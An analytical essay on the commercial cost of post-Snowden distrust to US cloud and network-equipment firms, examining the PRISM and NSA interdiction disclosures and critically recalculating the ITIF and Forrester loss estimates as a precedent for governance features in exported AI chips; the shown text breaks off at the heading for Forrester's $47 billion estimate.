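# What post-Snowden distrust cost US technology firms, and what it suggests about controls built into exported chips

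## The disclosures and how a lost sale is measured

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the NSA obtained foreign users' data from US internet companies, and later releases described how it tampered with network equipment on its way to foreign buyers. Analysts soon forecast large losses for the American technology industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, projected $21.5 billion to $35 billion in lost cloud revenue over three years. The research firm Forrester estimated losses as high as $180 billion, then lowered its estimate to $47 billion. Cisco, which makes routers and other network equipment, reported falling orders in China and other emerging markets.

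The episode matters again because some American policymakers want exported AI chips to carry governance features, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that let someone other than the owner verify or limit the chip's location or use. Foreign buyers may see these features as surveillance tools, whatever their designers intend. US firms' losses after 2013, and the share of them caused by distrust, are a precedent for how much that suspicion could cost.

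### What the documents revealed

The June 2013 stories concerned PRISM, an NSA programme for obtaining user data from US internet companies. The leaked slides named Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. The Washington Post and the Guardian reported that the agency tapped these services' servers directly. Many of the companies quickly denied this, according to the ABA Journal's *US also collects Internet data*. Google replied that the government had no direct access and that the company handed over data only in accordance with the law, according to a summary in Privacy International's *Technology giants implicated in PRISM surveillance system*.

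The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) gave an official account a year later. Section 702 of US surveillance law lets the government target people who are not Americans and whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. A special court approves the categories of information and the procedures, but not the individual targets. The government then serves a written directive on a provider. To get one person's messages, the NSA chooses a "selector", which can be an email address but not a name or keyword, and the FBI sends it to the provider on the NSA's behalf. The provider must then hand over what passes to or from that address until the government withdraws the selector. The government estimated that it targeted 89,138 people under Section 702 in 2013. As of mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91% of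 the internet communications that the NSA acquired each year under that law.

PRISM was narrower than the first headlines suggested, but the details gave foreign customers little comfort. The law allowed the NSA to target only foreigners abroad, and a provider could challenge a directive in court but could not simply refuse it. Customers therefore worried about the provider's nationality. The obvious response was to store their data with a non-American company, but this offered only partial protection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained that the NSA also collected messages from the companies that run the internet's backbone, where it could pick up the traffic of people whose own email provider was foreign.

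Equipment makers came into the story six months later, in December 2013, when the German magazine Der Spiegel described an NSA catalogue of tools for getting into hardware from Cisco, Dell, Juniper, HP and the Chinese firm Huawei. The magazine saw no sign that the companies had helped, according to WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*, and the companies said they did not modify their equipment for government agencies. Der Spiegel also reported that the NSA sometimes had shipments of electronics intercepted so that it could add spyware before they reached customers.

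In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published, with his book *No Place to Hide*, a photograph of an NSA team opening a Cisco shipment. Engadget reported it in *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). The photograph came from an internal newsletter item, the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), in which the head of the department responsible described how the agency and its partners divert shipments of servers and routers to a secret location. Staff there install a "beacon", an implant that will later contact the NSA over the network, then repack the device and put it back in transit. In the newsletter's example, the equipment was for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which was building part of the country's internet backbone. The beacon contacted the NSA several months after delivery. The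 agency then discovered that a mobile phone network ran over the same backbone, and it began to copy call records that included subscribers' locations.

This is called supply-chain interdiction, which means intercepting equipment in shipment to implant surveillance tools before it reaches the buyer. In October 2014, The Intercept's *Core Secrets* quoted another NSA document that refers to "interdiction activities that focus on modifying equipment in a target's supply chain". The implant is a backdoor, a hidden means of access that the buyer has not agreed to. PRISM, by contrast, relied on legal demands to companies that already held the data.

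That difference shaped what each industry could say in its own defence. Cloud companies had to admit that the law could compel them to cooperate, while Cisco's general counsel could say that the company had never worked with the government to weaken its products. Cisco also complained to the President, as Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* reported. Even if the general counsel's statement was true, a buyer still needed to know whether anyone had opened the particular box it bought, and nobody at Cisco could tell it. Changing suppliers was not a sure solution either, because Huawei's equipment was in the same catalogue.

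The head of the NSA department wrote the newsletter item about interdiction in June 2010, but it became public only on 13 May 2014. Foreign buyers kept ordering routers in between because they did not know about the practice. Any estimate of sales lost to interdiction therefore has to start from the date of publication, not from when the practice began.

### Distrust before 2013

Many foreign buyers had doubts about American technology firms before the Snowden disclosures of 2013. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, widened the government's power to obtain information about terrorism suspects, and many foreign customers understood it to cover any data an American company held, in any country. In 2008 staff at a Canadian university filed a grievance because their outsourced email ran through the United States (Out-Law, 2011). In June 2011 a journalist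 asked Gordon Frazer, Microsoft's managing director in Britain, whether data in the company's European centres would stay in Europe under any circumstances. "Microsoft cannot provide those guarantees," he said. "Neither can any other company." That same year, members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether it knew that US authorities could reach such data (in 't Veld, Ludford and colleagues, 2011, *Access to EU data by US authorities*).

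*European Protectionism in Cloud Computing*, a law journal article by Billings that predates the disclosures, collects advertising from European competitors who saw a chance to win customers. The head of Deutsche Telekom's services arm promised that a German cloud would be safe, and two Swedish firms offered a haven from the Patriot Act. Billings doubted these claims because, in his reading, the Act could reach providers that operated entirely within the European Union, and European privacy law added little protection where national security was at stake.

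It is harder to say how much business was lost as a result, and a Dutch case from 2011 shows why. Ivo Opstelten, the Dutch minister of safety and justice, said that the government might exclude American cloud firms from its contracts. Within weeks he backed away. CIO Australia's *Dutch minister changes Patriot Act stance* reported that he now called the problem a conflict of laws for governments to settle, and that American providers could go on doing business in the Netherlands. Yet in 2013 Quartz still wrote that the Patriot Act kept the Dutch from using American cloud services, as if the government had carried out the exclusion.

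The British defence company BAE Systems did drop a plan to use a US cloud service. Its head of strategy and design, Charles Newhouse, told a London conference that BAE had meant to adopt Microsoft's Office 365 for some unrestricted material, but its lawyers refused because nobody could guarantee that the data would stay in Europe and out of reach of the Patriot Act. Newhouse also complained of recent cloud outages and of how little a customer could do about them, according to CRN's *Patriot Act Fears Squash UK Defense Company's Microsoft Cloud Plan* (2011), so distrust may not have been the only reason for the lost sale.

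An analyst in Forrester's *A European Perspective On The USA PATRIOT Act* expected European worry about the Act to last for some time. If he was right, American cloud firms would have lost some European contracts in 2014 even if Snowden had disclosed nothing, so only the losses beyond those can be attributed to his disclosures.

### What counts as a loss

The word "additional" needs a definition. The counterfactual is what a firm's sales would have been had the disclosures not happened, and a loss is the gap between that and its actual sales:

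loss = counterfactual sales − actual sales

Comparing sales with the previous year's is a different calculation, and it can overstate or understate the loss. Suppose an American firm sold $100 million of routers abroad in one year and, in a fast-growing market, would have sold $120 million the next year without the disclosures. If the disclosures scare off some buyers and it sells only $112 million, they have cost it $8 million in sales even though its revenue rose by 12%.

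A year later the frightened buyers have come back. The firm announces a new model for the following spring, customers wait for it, and orders drop from $112 million to $95 million. Newspapers report a 15% fall, but customers would have waited anyway, so the counterfactual is also $95 million and the loss is zero. The fall is in orders, which are purchases that customers commit to in a period. The firm often records the revenue later, so the dip may appear in its accounts only after the new model has revived demand.

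Analysts cannot observe the counterfactual, so they usually estimate it from a benchmark that the disclosures should not have affected: the firm's earlier trend, its sales in other regions, or the sales of a foreign rival in the same market. Using a rival can overstate the loss, because the rival may gain the sales that the American firm loses. Suppose a German competitor also started at $100 million and would also have reached $120 million, but the frightened buyers take their $8 million to it. The German firm sells $128 million and the American one $112 million. The gap between them is $16 million, twice the true loss, because the same $8 million is subtracted from one firm's sales and added to the other's.

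Even the actual sales of cloud services are uncertain. The US International Trade Commission acknowledged in an August 2013 report, covered by VOA, that digital trade is difficult to estimate.

### Other reasons for falling sales

Three causes other than distrust could produce the same falling figures. Two are ordinary parts of business. In an economic slowdown, telecoms operators and companies put off buying equipment from every supplier. In a product cycle, customers hold back before a new model, as in the example above, or a firm's range ages while a competitor's does not. An analyst can often check for both, since a slowdown should also hurt suppliers whom buyers do not suspect, and a product gap should also reduce sales in countries where buyers are not worried about the NSA.

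Substitution policy, a government's effort to replace foreign products with domestic ones, makes it harder to attribute lost sales to the disclosures because it was under way before PRISM became public. In April 2013 the Office of the United States Trade Representative, in its *2013 Section 1377 Review*, complained that the Chinese government owned the country's three main telecoms operators and appeared to use them to promote indigenous standards for network equipment. It also raised concerns about local-content requirements in Brazil, Indonesia and India. Some of the orders that American equipment makers later missed in those markets would probably have gone to local suppliers anyway.

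The disclosures then gave such policies a new justification. ITIF warned in August 2013 that some countries might use PRISM as an excuse for protectionism. That same month, according to VOA, the German government responded to the affair with initial plans to make European technology companies a more attractive alternative to American ones. A distrust loss is a sale lost because buyers, or the governments directing them, feared surveillance or remote control. If a ministry orders its agencies to drop American routers out of that fear, the lost sales count as distrust losses, even though a domestic firm gains by them. They don't count if the ministry had wanted a domestic supplier all along and used the disclosures as an excuse, though the disclosures may have changed when it gave the order. The two cases look nearly identical from outside, and the best clue is timing. Whatever a government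 had already planned by May 2013 belongs in the counterfactual, while a sudden acceleration afterwards needs another explanation.

### How far to trust the evidence

Of the six kinds of evidence on these losses, statistical studies rank highest because they show how they estimate what would have happened without the disclosures, use data from many firms or countries, and report a margin of error. But they can't reliably separate two causes that affect the same firms at the same time, as distrust and substitution policy may have done in China. Studies of share prices are also limited because they measure what investors expected, not what customers bought.

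Market shares are also measured outcomes, and they exclude the effect of growth or shrinkage in the whole market. (A fall from 75% to 65% is a fall of 10 percentage points, or 13% of the original share.) Shares are good evidence of the size of a change but poor evidence of its cause. A share can fall because of an ageing product or a government order, and it can hold steady while a firm misses gains it would otherwise have made.

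With cancelled contracts, the cause is clearer but the scale is harder to measure. When a customer drops a supplier and cites surveillance, the cause is about as clear as it gets, though BAE's complaint about outages shows that a customer may have other reasons too. But one contract is weak evidence of losses across an industry, and a buyer who quietly leaves American firms off the shortlist has no contract to cancel, so that lost sale goes unrecorded.

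Executives' explanations are weaker evidence. Executives hear from buyers directly and know their order books, but they also have reasons to distort what they report. They may prefer to blame the NSA rather than the product for a bad quarter, or to deny a problem when customers are nervous. After June 2013, many firms also wanted Washington to rein in surveillance, and reporting large losses helped their case.

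Opinion surveys record what people say they will do. The most important one in 2013 came from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its summary, *Government Access to Information* (2013), reported that 56% of respondents outside the United States were now less likely to use an American cloud provider. SC Media's *Overseas companies reluctant to use U.S. cloud after Snowden, NSA leaks* put the number of these respondents at 207; 10%, or about 21 people, had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 31% reported no effect on their plans. The cancelled projects may have been large or trivial. Respondents volunteered by answering an open invitation whose title, *Official CSA Snowden/NSA/Patriot Act Survey* (2013), was hardly neutral. The Alliance collected the answers between 25 June and 9 July, at the height of the news coverage, and conceded that its members worry about trust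 more than most, as Associations Now's *How the NSA Scandal Is Hurting Cloud Computing* (2013) reported. The survey is decent evidence that the disclosures alarmed security-minded customers, but very weak evidence of how much money they moved.

Forecasts are the weakest evidence because they are made before anyone knows whether the sales will take place. They can also be no better than their inputs, and a main input to ITIF's estimate was the Alliance's survey. ITIF called the estimate preliminary, and Quartz considered it closer to a back-of-the-envelope calculation than to rigorous analysis. But the estimate covers a specific market and year, so it can be checked against later figures.

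## ITIF's projection of $21.5 billion to $35 billion in lost cloud revenue

ITIF announced its estimate on 5 August 2013, two months after the first PRISM stories. The estimate comes from *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (2013), a short paper by Daniel Castro, a senior analyst at ITIF. Castro forecast how much foreign revenue American cloud firms, which rent out storage, computing power and software over the internet, would lose from 2014 to 2016. An appendix gives his yearly figures, so readers can reproduce the calculation.

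ITIF was founded in 2006, describes itself as nonpartisan, and takes money from corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. Its *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Meta and Microsoft among the donors who gave more than $10,000 in its latest fiscal year. The list doesn't show who funded ITIF's work in 2013, but ITIF already had ties to the industry then. In *Calculating PRISM's Carnage*, Bekker (2013) wrote that ITIF's members included executives from Microsoft, Cisco and HP. He called ITIF a lobbying organisation and warned that lobbying groups almost always overestimate what government actions cost industry. These ties don't justify dismissing Castro's estimate, but they are a good reason to check his calculations.

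Castro asked the US government to declassify more about PRISM and let companies reveal what the government had requested from them. He also asked it to negotiate international rules, for instance in the trade agreement it was then discussing with the European Union, that would make clear what companies everywhere disclose to governments. Neither measure would have reduced the surveillance. Castro argued that customers gained less than they might suppose by storing data outside the United States, because most developed countries have treaties that help them obtain data from abroad, and German intelligence could monitor telecommunications without a court order. If he was right, more openness might win back some customers even if the NSA collected as much as before.

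### How Castro reached the totals

For each year Castro needed the size of the cloud market outside the United States, the share of it that American firms would have held without the disclosures, and the share he expected them to hold after the disclosures. He labelled the two shares "pre-PRISM" and "post-PRISM", although PRISM itself was years old by then. The first share is his counterfactual, and the loss follows from the gap:

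loss = non-US market × (share without the disclosures − share with them)

Every figure in the table is a forecast, and the dollar amounts are in billions.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market outside the US | $75.9 | $84.8 | $113.9 | |
| US firms' share without the disclosures | 85% | 80% | 75% | |
| US firms' share, low case | 80% | 73% | 65% | |
| US firms' share, high case | 80% | 70% | 55% | |
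| Loss, low case | $3.8 | $6.4 | $11.4 | $21.5 |
| Loss, high case | $3.8 | $8.5 | $22.8 | $35.0 |

The 2016 column starts from a forecast that the whole world would spend $207.0 billion on cloud services that year. Castro assigned $93.2 billion of this to the American market, where he assumed that US firms would lose nothing, which left $113.9 billion abroad after rounding. Without the disclosures, American firms would have taken 75% of that, or $85.4 billion. In the low case they take 65%, or $74.0 billion, and so lose $11.4 billion. In the high case they take 55%, or $62.6 billion, and lose $22.8 billion. Castro did the same for the other two years and added up the results. (His 2015 low case contains a small rounding quirk: the dollar figures fit a share of 72.5%, not the 73% he printed. With exactly 73%, the three-year total would be $21.1 billion.)

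Castro wrote that American firms might lose 10% or 20% of the foreign market, by which he meant percentage points of the whole market outside the United States, in 2016 only. Because the firms start with 75% of that market, their own foreign revenue that year falls by a larger percentage, 13% in the low case and 27% in the high case. Over the three years together, they lose about 10% or 16% of the $217.7 billion they would otherwise have earned abroad.

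The final year of the forecast accounts for more than half of each total, 53% in the low case and 65% in the high case. The 2014 losses are the same in both cases. Hacking, Distributed's *Cost of Surveilling the Cloud* (2013) gave a sensible reason for this pattern, which is that cloud customers are slow to switch providers. But the pattern means most of the projected loss depends on the year Castro knew least about. It also makes the forecast hard to test early, since he expected a loss of only 5 percentage points in 2014 and made no estimate for 2013.

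Castro expected foreign competitors to catch up even without the disclosures, reducing American firms' share of the market from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016. If their share had fallen by exactly those 10 points, the loss from the disclosures would have been zero.

Castro's forecast is also consistent with rising revenue. American firms' foreign revenue grows by 22% between 2014 and 2016 in his low case, from $60.7 billion to $74.0 billion, and by 3% in his high case. The test of his forecast is whether the American share in 2016 was well below what it would have been without the Snowden revelations. Castro put that baseline at 75%.

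Castro gave no source for that 75%, nor for the 85% and 80% before it. Each percentage point of the 2016 market is worth about $1.1 billion, so a modest error in the baseline changes the estimated loss substantially. If American firms would have held 70% without the disclosures and ended up with 65%, the loss would be $5.7 billion, half of Castro's low figure for that year, even though he had predicted their actual share correctly. Later market data can't show which baseline was right.

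### The size of the market

Castro did give sources for his market sizes, but he assembled the world totals from forecasts that the research firm Gartner had made in different years. As a result, his market grows by 8% in 2015 and then by 29% in 2016, an odd jump that he doesn't explain. A single Gartner forecast from August 2012, which the Czech technology site Feedit reprinted in *Globální trh cloudových služeb přesáhne v roce 2016 dvě stě miliard dolarů* (2012), has much smoother growth of 17% and 15%. Its 2016 total of $206.6 billion is almost the same as Castro's, so combining forecasts has little effect on the most important year.

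The split between American and foreign customers matters more. Castro took it from a 2010 report by another research firm, MarketsandMarkets. Gartner's 2012 forecast put the 2016 market at $121.9 billion in North America and $84.7 billion in the rest of the world. Castro's foreign market is $113.9 billion, about a third larger. Gartner counted Canada with the United States, but Canada is too small to explain a $29 billion gap. Keeping Castro's market shares but using Gartner's regional figures for all three years reduces the projected loss to about $17 billion to $28 billion.

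Castro also called his $207 billion the "enterprise public cloud computing market", which suggests companies renting servers and software. Gartner used a much wider definition that included online advertising, which it forecast in 2012 would make up about 47% of all public cloud spending through 2016. Castro could have seen the problem in one of the Gartner releases he cited, which put advertising at 48% of the market in 2012, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*.

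A German manufacturer may refuse to keep its designs on an American server and still buy advertisements from Google, because an advertisement contains nothing secret. Distrust could reduce advertising revenue indirectly, if enough users left American websites, but the survey Castro relied on asked about cloud providers and projects. Removing advertising lowers his range to roughly $11 billion to $19 billion, and applying Gartner's regional split as well lowers it to roughly $9 billion to $15 billion. Both ranges are rough because they assume that advertising made up the same share of the market abroad as worldwide, but they cut his projection by about half without changing his assumptions about how customers would behave.

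The world total he used for 2016 was close to Gartner's (2017) estimate of $219.6 billion, which was 6% higher and included $90.3 billion of advertising.

### From a survey to a market share

Castro's main evidence that customers would leave was the Cloud Security Alliance survey, which received 456 responses. SC Media reported that 234 came from the United States and 222 from elsewhere, including 138 from Europe. *US tech firms losing business over PRISM* (2013) put the Alliance's membership at about 48,000, so less than 1% of members took part.

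The respondents were volunteers. Of the 207 foreigners who answered the main question, 10% had cancelled a project. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error for that figure would be about 4 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't apply to volunteers, because it doesn't account for differences between people who chose to answer and those who didn't.

The Alliance had cautioned that its members did not represent the whole industry, according to a Reuters analysis that Business Insider ran as *How The NSA Revelations May Actually Be Helping The US Tech Industry* (2013). Castro conceded that "the data are still thin" but did not pass on the warning. He also left out the 31% of foreign respondents who reported no effect on their plans. He reported that 36% of American respondents found it harder to do business abroad because of the leaks; the other 64% did not find it harder.

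Even with a better sample, the argument would have had a gap. Castro concluded from the survey answers that American firms could "reasonably" expect to lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market, but he gave no formula for getting from one to the other. Because the survey counted people and market share is measured in money, he needed to know how much each unhappy customer spent and how much of that spending it would move elsewhere.

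Even on the generous assumption that the respondents mirrored the foreign market, the survey can support a loss of 2 percentage points or of 20, and it gives no basis for choosing between them. If the 10% who had cancelled a project took all their cloud spending from American firms to foreign ones, and nobody else moved, the Americans would lose 10 points, which is Castro's low case. But a company that cancels one project may keep several others. If these customers moved only a fifth of their spending, the loss would be 2 points, or about $2.3 billion in 2016. If instead the 56% who were less likely to use an American provider moved a tenth of their spending, the loss would be 5.6 points. If they moved a little over a third, it would be 20 points, which is Castro's high case.

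Castro also cited Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, which reported that its revenue rose by 45% in the month after the disclosures. That figure is self-reported, covers a single month, and doesn't show how many of the new customers had left American providers. The German interior minister advised anyone who feared interception to avoid services that go through American servers, and German data protection authorities called for a halt to data transfers under Safe Harbor, a programme for sending personal data from the European Union to American companies. These statements show political pressure but don't measure lost sales. Castro thought the loss could exceed 20 points if governments shut American firms out. Some of that extra loss would be due to substitution policy, since he also documented European efforts to build a rival cloud industry before 2013. France, for example, had already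 invested €135 million in a joint venture.

### Criticism of the estimate, and the case for making it

Quartz made several of these objections within weeks. It called the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation because the survey took place while emotions were high, ITIF did not explain why its conclusion was reasonable, and ITIF assumed "current conditions" would continue. That assumption could fail in either direction, since customers might lose interest, or journalists might publish more documents and alarm them further, as they did that December.

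Frank Gillett, an analyst at Forrester, expected some financial damage but told a reporter, "I'd be surprised at anything of that magnitude," according to Elite E Services' *Thanks to the NSA, the Sky May Be Falling on U.S. Cloud* (2013). Few customers had cancelled contracts so far, and those who worried about the Patriot Act had already been avoiding American providers. This earlier avoidance is a strong objection to the survey in particular. A security manager who had ruled out American firms in 2011 could truthfully answer in 2013 that he was now less likely to use them, even though the disclosures had cost those firms nothing.

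The first reports from the industry seemed to support the sceptics. Reuters found in September 2013 that no publicly traded American company had yet cited Snowden in a securities filing, where firms must report events that matter to their business. People at Google, Microsoft and Amazon said they saw little or no effect. PropertyCasualty360 (2014) summarised Computerworld's year-end view of the impact as "less severe than expected". These reports are weak evidence against Castro's forecast, because they came before its first year and he expected most of the loss in its third, 2016.

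Google employees told Reuters they had noticed no significant impact. In the same month, Google told a federal court that the coverage was causing "substantial harm" to its reputation and business, while asking for permission to disclose more about its dealings with the intelligence agencies.

Six technology trade groups soon used Castro's high estimate, without the low one, in the same campaign. Their August 2013 letter to the White House urged surveillance reform and cited a "study" that predicted a $35 billion shortfall by 2016. When Reuters asked Ed Black, the president of one of those groups, for numbers, he said he had none and added, "Anybody who tells you they do is making it up." Schneier (2013), in *A Fraying of the Public/Private Surveillance Partnership*, wrongly attributed the $35 billion to the Cloud Security Alliance, which had published only the survey. A reader who saw both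 versions could easily think that two organisations had reached the same total independently.

There is still a good case for publishing such an estimate in August 2013. Washington was debating surveillance, and sales figures for 2016 would not exist until 2017. Without an estimate, officials could easily have treated the commercial cost as zero. In ITIF's press release, Castro argued that the potential economic costs deserved serious discussion alongside privacy and civil liberties. A rough figure is enough for that purpose. Even after the corrections for advertising and geography, his low case is about $9 billion, and a shift of a single percentage point would have cost American firms hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* also praised his reasoning, although it considered the total too low and doubted that customers would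 really act this way.

Castro also published every number he used, so a reader can replace the doubtful ones and see how much the total changes. ITIF's next estimate was harder to examine. In 2015, ITIF announced that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion (Fortune, 2015), but it gave no new total.

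## Forrester's $180 billion figure and its later estimate of $47 billion

Later in August 2013, Forrester analyst James Staten argued in a blog post for the firm that Castro's high estimate of $35 billion was too low. He put the possible loss at $180 billion by 2016, or about 25% of the revenue of all IT service providers. He assigned three quarters of that loss to firms outside the United States, and he did not expect it to happen. Newspapers and think tanks quoted the $180 billion figure for years, usually as a loss to American firms.

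### How Staten reached $180 billion

Staten kept Castro's $35 billion and added three more losses. All the figures are forecasts.

| Who loses the revenue | Why | Loss by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud providers | Foreign customers leave (Castro's high case) | $35 billion |
| US cloud providers | American companies avoid them for business abroad | $10 billion |
| Non-US cloud providers | Customers fear surveillance by other governments | $35 billion |
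| Non-US hosting and outsourcing firms | The same fear spreads beyond the cloud | $100 billion |
| Total | | $180 billion |

The $10 billion concerns American companies with customers abroad. Staten reasoned that the US government would have to subpoena such a company directly if it kept its French clients' data on its own machines, but could go to a cloud provider without the company knowing if the provider held the data. European privacy rules gave the company another reason to choose a European provider. He assumed that American providers would lose up to 20% of this business, which implies a total of about $50 billion, though he did not give that figure.

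The two largest additions follow from his view that the NSA was not unusual. Nearly every developed country had a similar agency, he wrote, and customers would soon learn to worry about those too. He therefore assumed that non-US cloud providers would lose as much as American ones. Hosting companies, which rent out servers, and outsourcing firms, which run a customer's computer systems for it, would suffer as well. Forrester put their market at three times the size of the cloud market, and three times $35 billion is $105 billion, which Staten apparently rounded down. (He called the $100 billion a "net" loss for non-US providers, so it might seem to include their $35 billion of cloud losses. But then the total would be $145 billion.)

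The calculation has three faults. Staten thought that Castro expected non-US providers to serve half of the cloud market. Castro had estimated that about half of the *customers* were outside the United States, and even in his high case American firms won most of those customers' spending. On Castro's high-case figures, non-US providers would earn about $92 billion abroad over the three years, and 20% of that is $18 billion, not $35 billion. If Staten scaled the $100 billion from the $35 billion, the $100 billion is also too high for the same reason.

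He also called the $180 billion a net loss for the whole service industry. But in Castro's model, the $35 billion that American firms lose goes to their foreign competitors, so the industry as a whole loses nothing. Much the same is true of the $10 billion. Foreign cloud providers would gain up to $45 billion from the Americans and lose $35 billion because customers fear their own governments, so they would gain overall.

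The 25% doesn't fit either, because Staten assumed that providers would lose at most 20% of the business open to them, and the whole market could hardly shrink by more than that. He seems to have compared three years of losses with one year of revenue. Castro's figure for the 2016 cloud market, plus hosting and outsourcing at three times that size, comes to about $830 billion, and $180 billion is 22% of that.

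This mattered mainly because readers missed the end of the post, where Staten called the picture "scary" but "probably unrealistic". Companies had been moving towards outsourcing for years because it was useful, and he thought most would find it too costly or complicated to turn back. That same month he told a reporter that a loss of 3% to 5% was more reasonable than 25% (Lemos, 2013, *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry*). Scaling down the $180 billion figure in proportion gives a loss of $22 billion to $36 billion worldwide, of which American firms would bear roughly $5 billion to $9 billion.

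### How a worldwide figure became an American loss

Staten's opening lines made the mistake easy to make. He began with Castro's estimate for the US cloud industry and said that the true figure could be as high as $180 billion, but he didn't mention foreign providers until several paragraphs later. Forrester then published a short notice about the post that left out the breakdown and the word "unrealistic".

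Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that US technology companies might lose $180 billion by 2016. Reason's *NSA Spying Could Cost U.S. Business Billions* presented the figure as lost overseas sales of American technology. *NSA spying could prove costly to Internet businesses, experts say* (Johnson, November 2013) gave it as $180 billion *a year*. Staten's own estimate of American firms' share was $45 billion over three years, or $15 billion a year, so Johnson's figure was twelve times too high.

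Some coverage of the $180 billion figure included the caveats. Business Standard's *Snooping saga* (2014), a syndicated New York Times story, noted that the figure covered web hosting and outsourcing and assumed the worst case, but the story was about American companies' losses. *Surveillance Costs* (Kehl, Bankston and colleagues, 2014), a report from the Washington think tank New America, correctly explained that the figure included foreign companies' losses but still listed it under costs to American companies. When that report came out, Gizmodo merged the two forecasts, which measured different things, into a single range of $22 billion to $180 billion for the cloud industry. Geller's *New report reveals the economic impact of NSA spying* was more careful, noting that the $180 billion included losses for foreign companies.

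*NSA spying harms the economy, as well*, from R Street, another think tank, made the strongest claim. It reported that American companies could lose up to $180 billion, then declared that the estimates "have turned into reality". Its evidence was an Associated Press passage about a few lost deals and one cancelled German contract, which could not have confirmed a forecast of that size.

Lemos's account is harder to dismiss because he had interviewed Staten. He wrote that Forrester had raised the loss to US cloud companies to $80 billion and added $100 billion from American managed-service providers, which run IT systems for their customers, so the whole $180 billion would be lost by American firms. But Staten's post plainly assigns the $100 billion to "non-US based service providers", and his own text is better evidence of what he meant than a reporter's summary. Still, Lemos's version shows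 that the post left out losses to American managed-service providers, whom foreign customers would presumably distrust too if they distrusted American cloud firms.

By March 2014 he was publicly playing down the number. "I was explicitly painting the worst case," he told Snyder (2014), adding that there was too little evidence for a doomsday scenario. He had just heard from a large French retailer and a major German manufacturer that had left American firms out of their bidding, although those firms would normally have been strong candidates. Neither company gave security as the reason. Such cases were hard to interpret, so Forrester decided to survey customers to try to measure the losses.

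### The 2014 survey

Forrester surveyed more than 3,000 businesses by phone and online in June and July 2014, according to Nextgov's *Foreign Tech Firms Seemingly Unfazed By NSA Surveillance Revelations* (2015). The respondents were business and technology managers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The survey did not cover China, where American equipment makers were reporting some of their worst results.

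Forrester put its questions about PRISM to the 1,668 respondents outside the United States. The Register's *Snowden didn't scare many out of US clouds says Forrester* (2015) printed their wording. Forrester first asked whether the respondent's company had stopped or cut its spending on internet services from US firms in the past year because of "these security concerns", and 26% said yes. It then asked the 427 who had cut back why they had moved away from American firms, and 34% chose fear of spying by intelligence agencies. Others cited local laws or greater comfort with a domestic provider.

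So the 34% is a share of the companies that cut back, not of all foreign companies, though some press reports blurred the two. About 145 companies, or 9% of the foreign sample, had reduced their spending and named spying as a reason. SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015) gives the same 9% figure. The Register doubted that the two percentages could be multiplied, because Forrester had not explained its samples. But 427 is 26% of 1,668, so the 427 companies do seem to be all those that answered yes to the first question.

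"Dump" is too strong, since companies that only trimmed their spending also counted. Oddly, two thirds of the companies that said they had cut back because of security concerns did not then mention spying. Some probably answered yes to the first question for other reasons. Others may have been thinking of a local law, and if a government passed that law because it feared the NSA, the lost sales also resulted from distrust. The share of foreign companies that cut spending out of distrust is therefore probably between 9% and 26%.

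Another survey gave a similar result. NTT Communications, a Japanese company that itself sells cloud services, commissioned a poll of 1,000 IT managers in early 2014. One in six were delaying or cancelling cloud contracts because of the disclosures, according to Pinsent Masons' *Survey reveals impact of Snowden leaks on business attitudes to cloud computing*. Forrester's survey is better evidence that some customers left than the Cloud Security Alliance's 2013 survey, because it sampled eight times as many foreign companies and asked, a year after the first headlines, what they had already done. Neither survey shows how much money each company moved.

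Trust in American firms was low even among companies that stayed. The Register reported that 53% of the foreign respondents would not trust US companies with any critical business data. According to Nextgov, only 8% would trust an American outsourcer with their intellectual property, and only 4% with patient records. Almost a third also worried about spying by other countries, including their own, which supports the weaker half of Staten's argument, that customers would come to suspect other governments. On average, respondents kept about two thirds of their data in-house, so the most sensitive material may never have been with a provider.

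### Encryption instead of leaving

Most of these companies could protect themselves another way. In his 2013 post, Staten had told customers to "bring your own encryption", which means that the customer encrypts its data before sending it to the provider and keeps the key. If the NSA then serves a directive on the provider, the provider can hand over only data that nobody can read without the key. The customer can therefore keep using the service, and the American firm doesn't lose the sale.

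Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reported that more than 90% of those surveyed said the leak had led to greater use of encryption. Nextgov described the result more loosely, saying that 90% had taken steps to encrypt their data, which a company might do to keep out ordinary criminals. Other evidence suggests that the disclosures played a part. In late 2014, encryption for Amazon's and Salesforce's cloud services was among the fastest-growing subjects of clients' questions, and Forrester's *Cloud Security Continues to Be a Work in Progress* credited the NSA with making it popular.

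This remedy works well for stored files, but a provider that has to search the data or calculate with them usually needs to read them. The Register reported that Forrester praised a new Amazon service in which Amazon encrypts data with keys the customer controls. The service is convenient, but customers have to trust Amazon more than if they encrypted the data themselves.

Customers also bear some of the cost of distrust because they have to buy and run encryption, and estimates of American firms' lost sales leave out that expense. Some of the money went to other American companies, such as Venafi, a Utah security firm that told Johnson its business was growing very rapidly. Encryption would be less useful to buyers of AI chips with governance features if they feared remote control, because it hides data but does not stop anyone from disabling hardware.

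### The estimate of $47 billion

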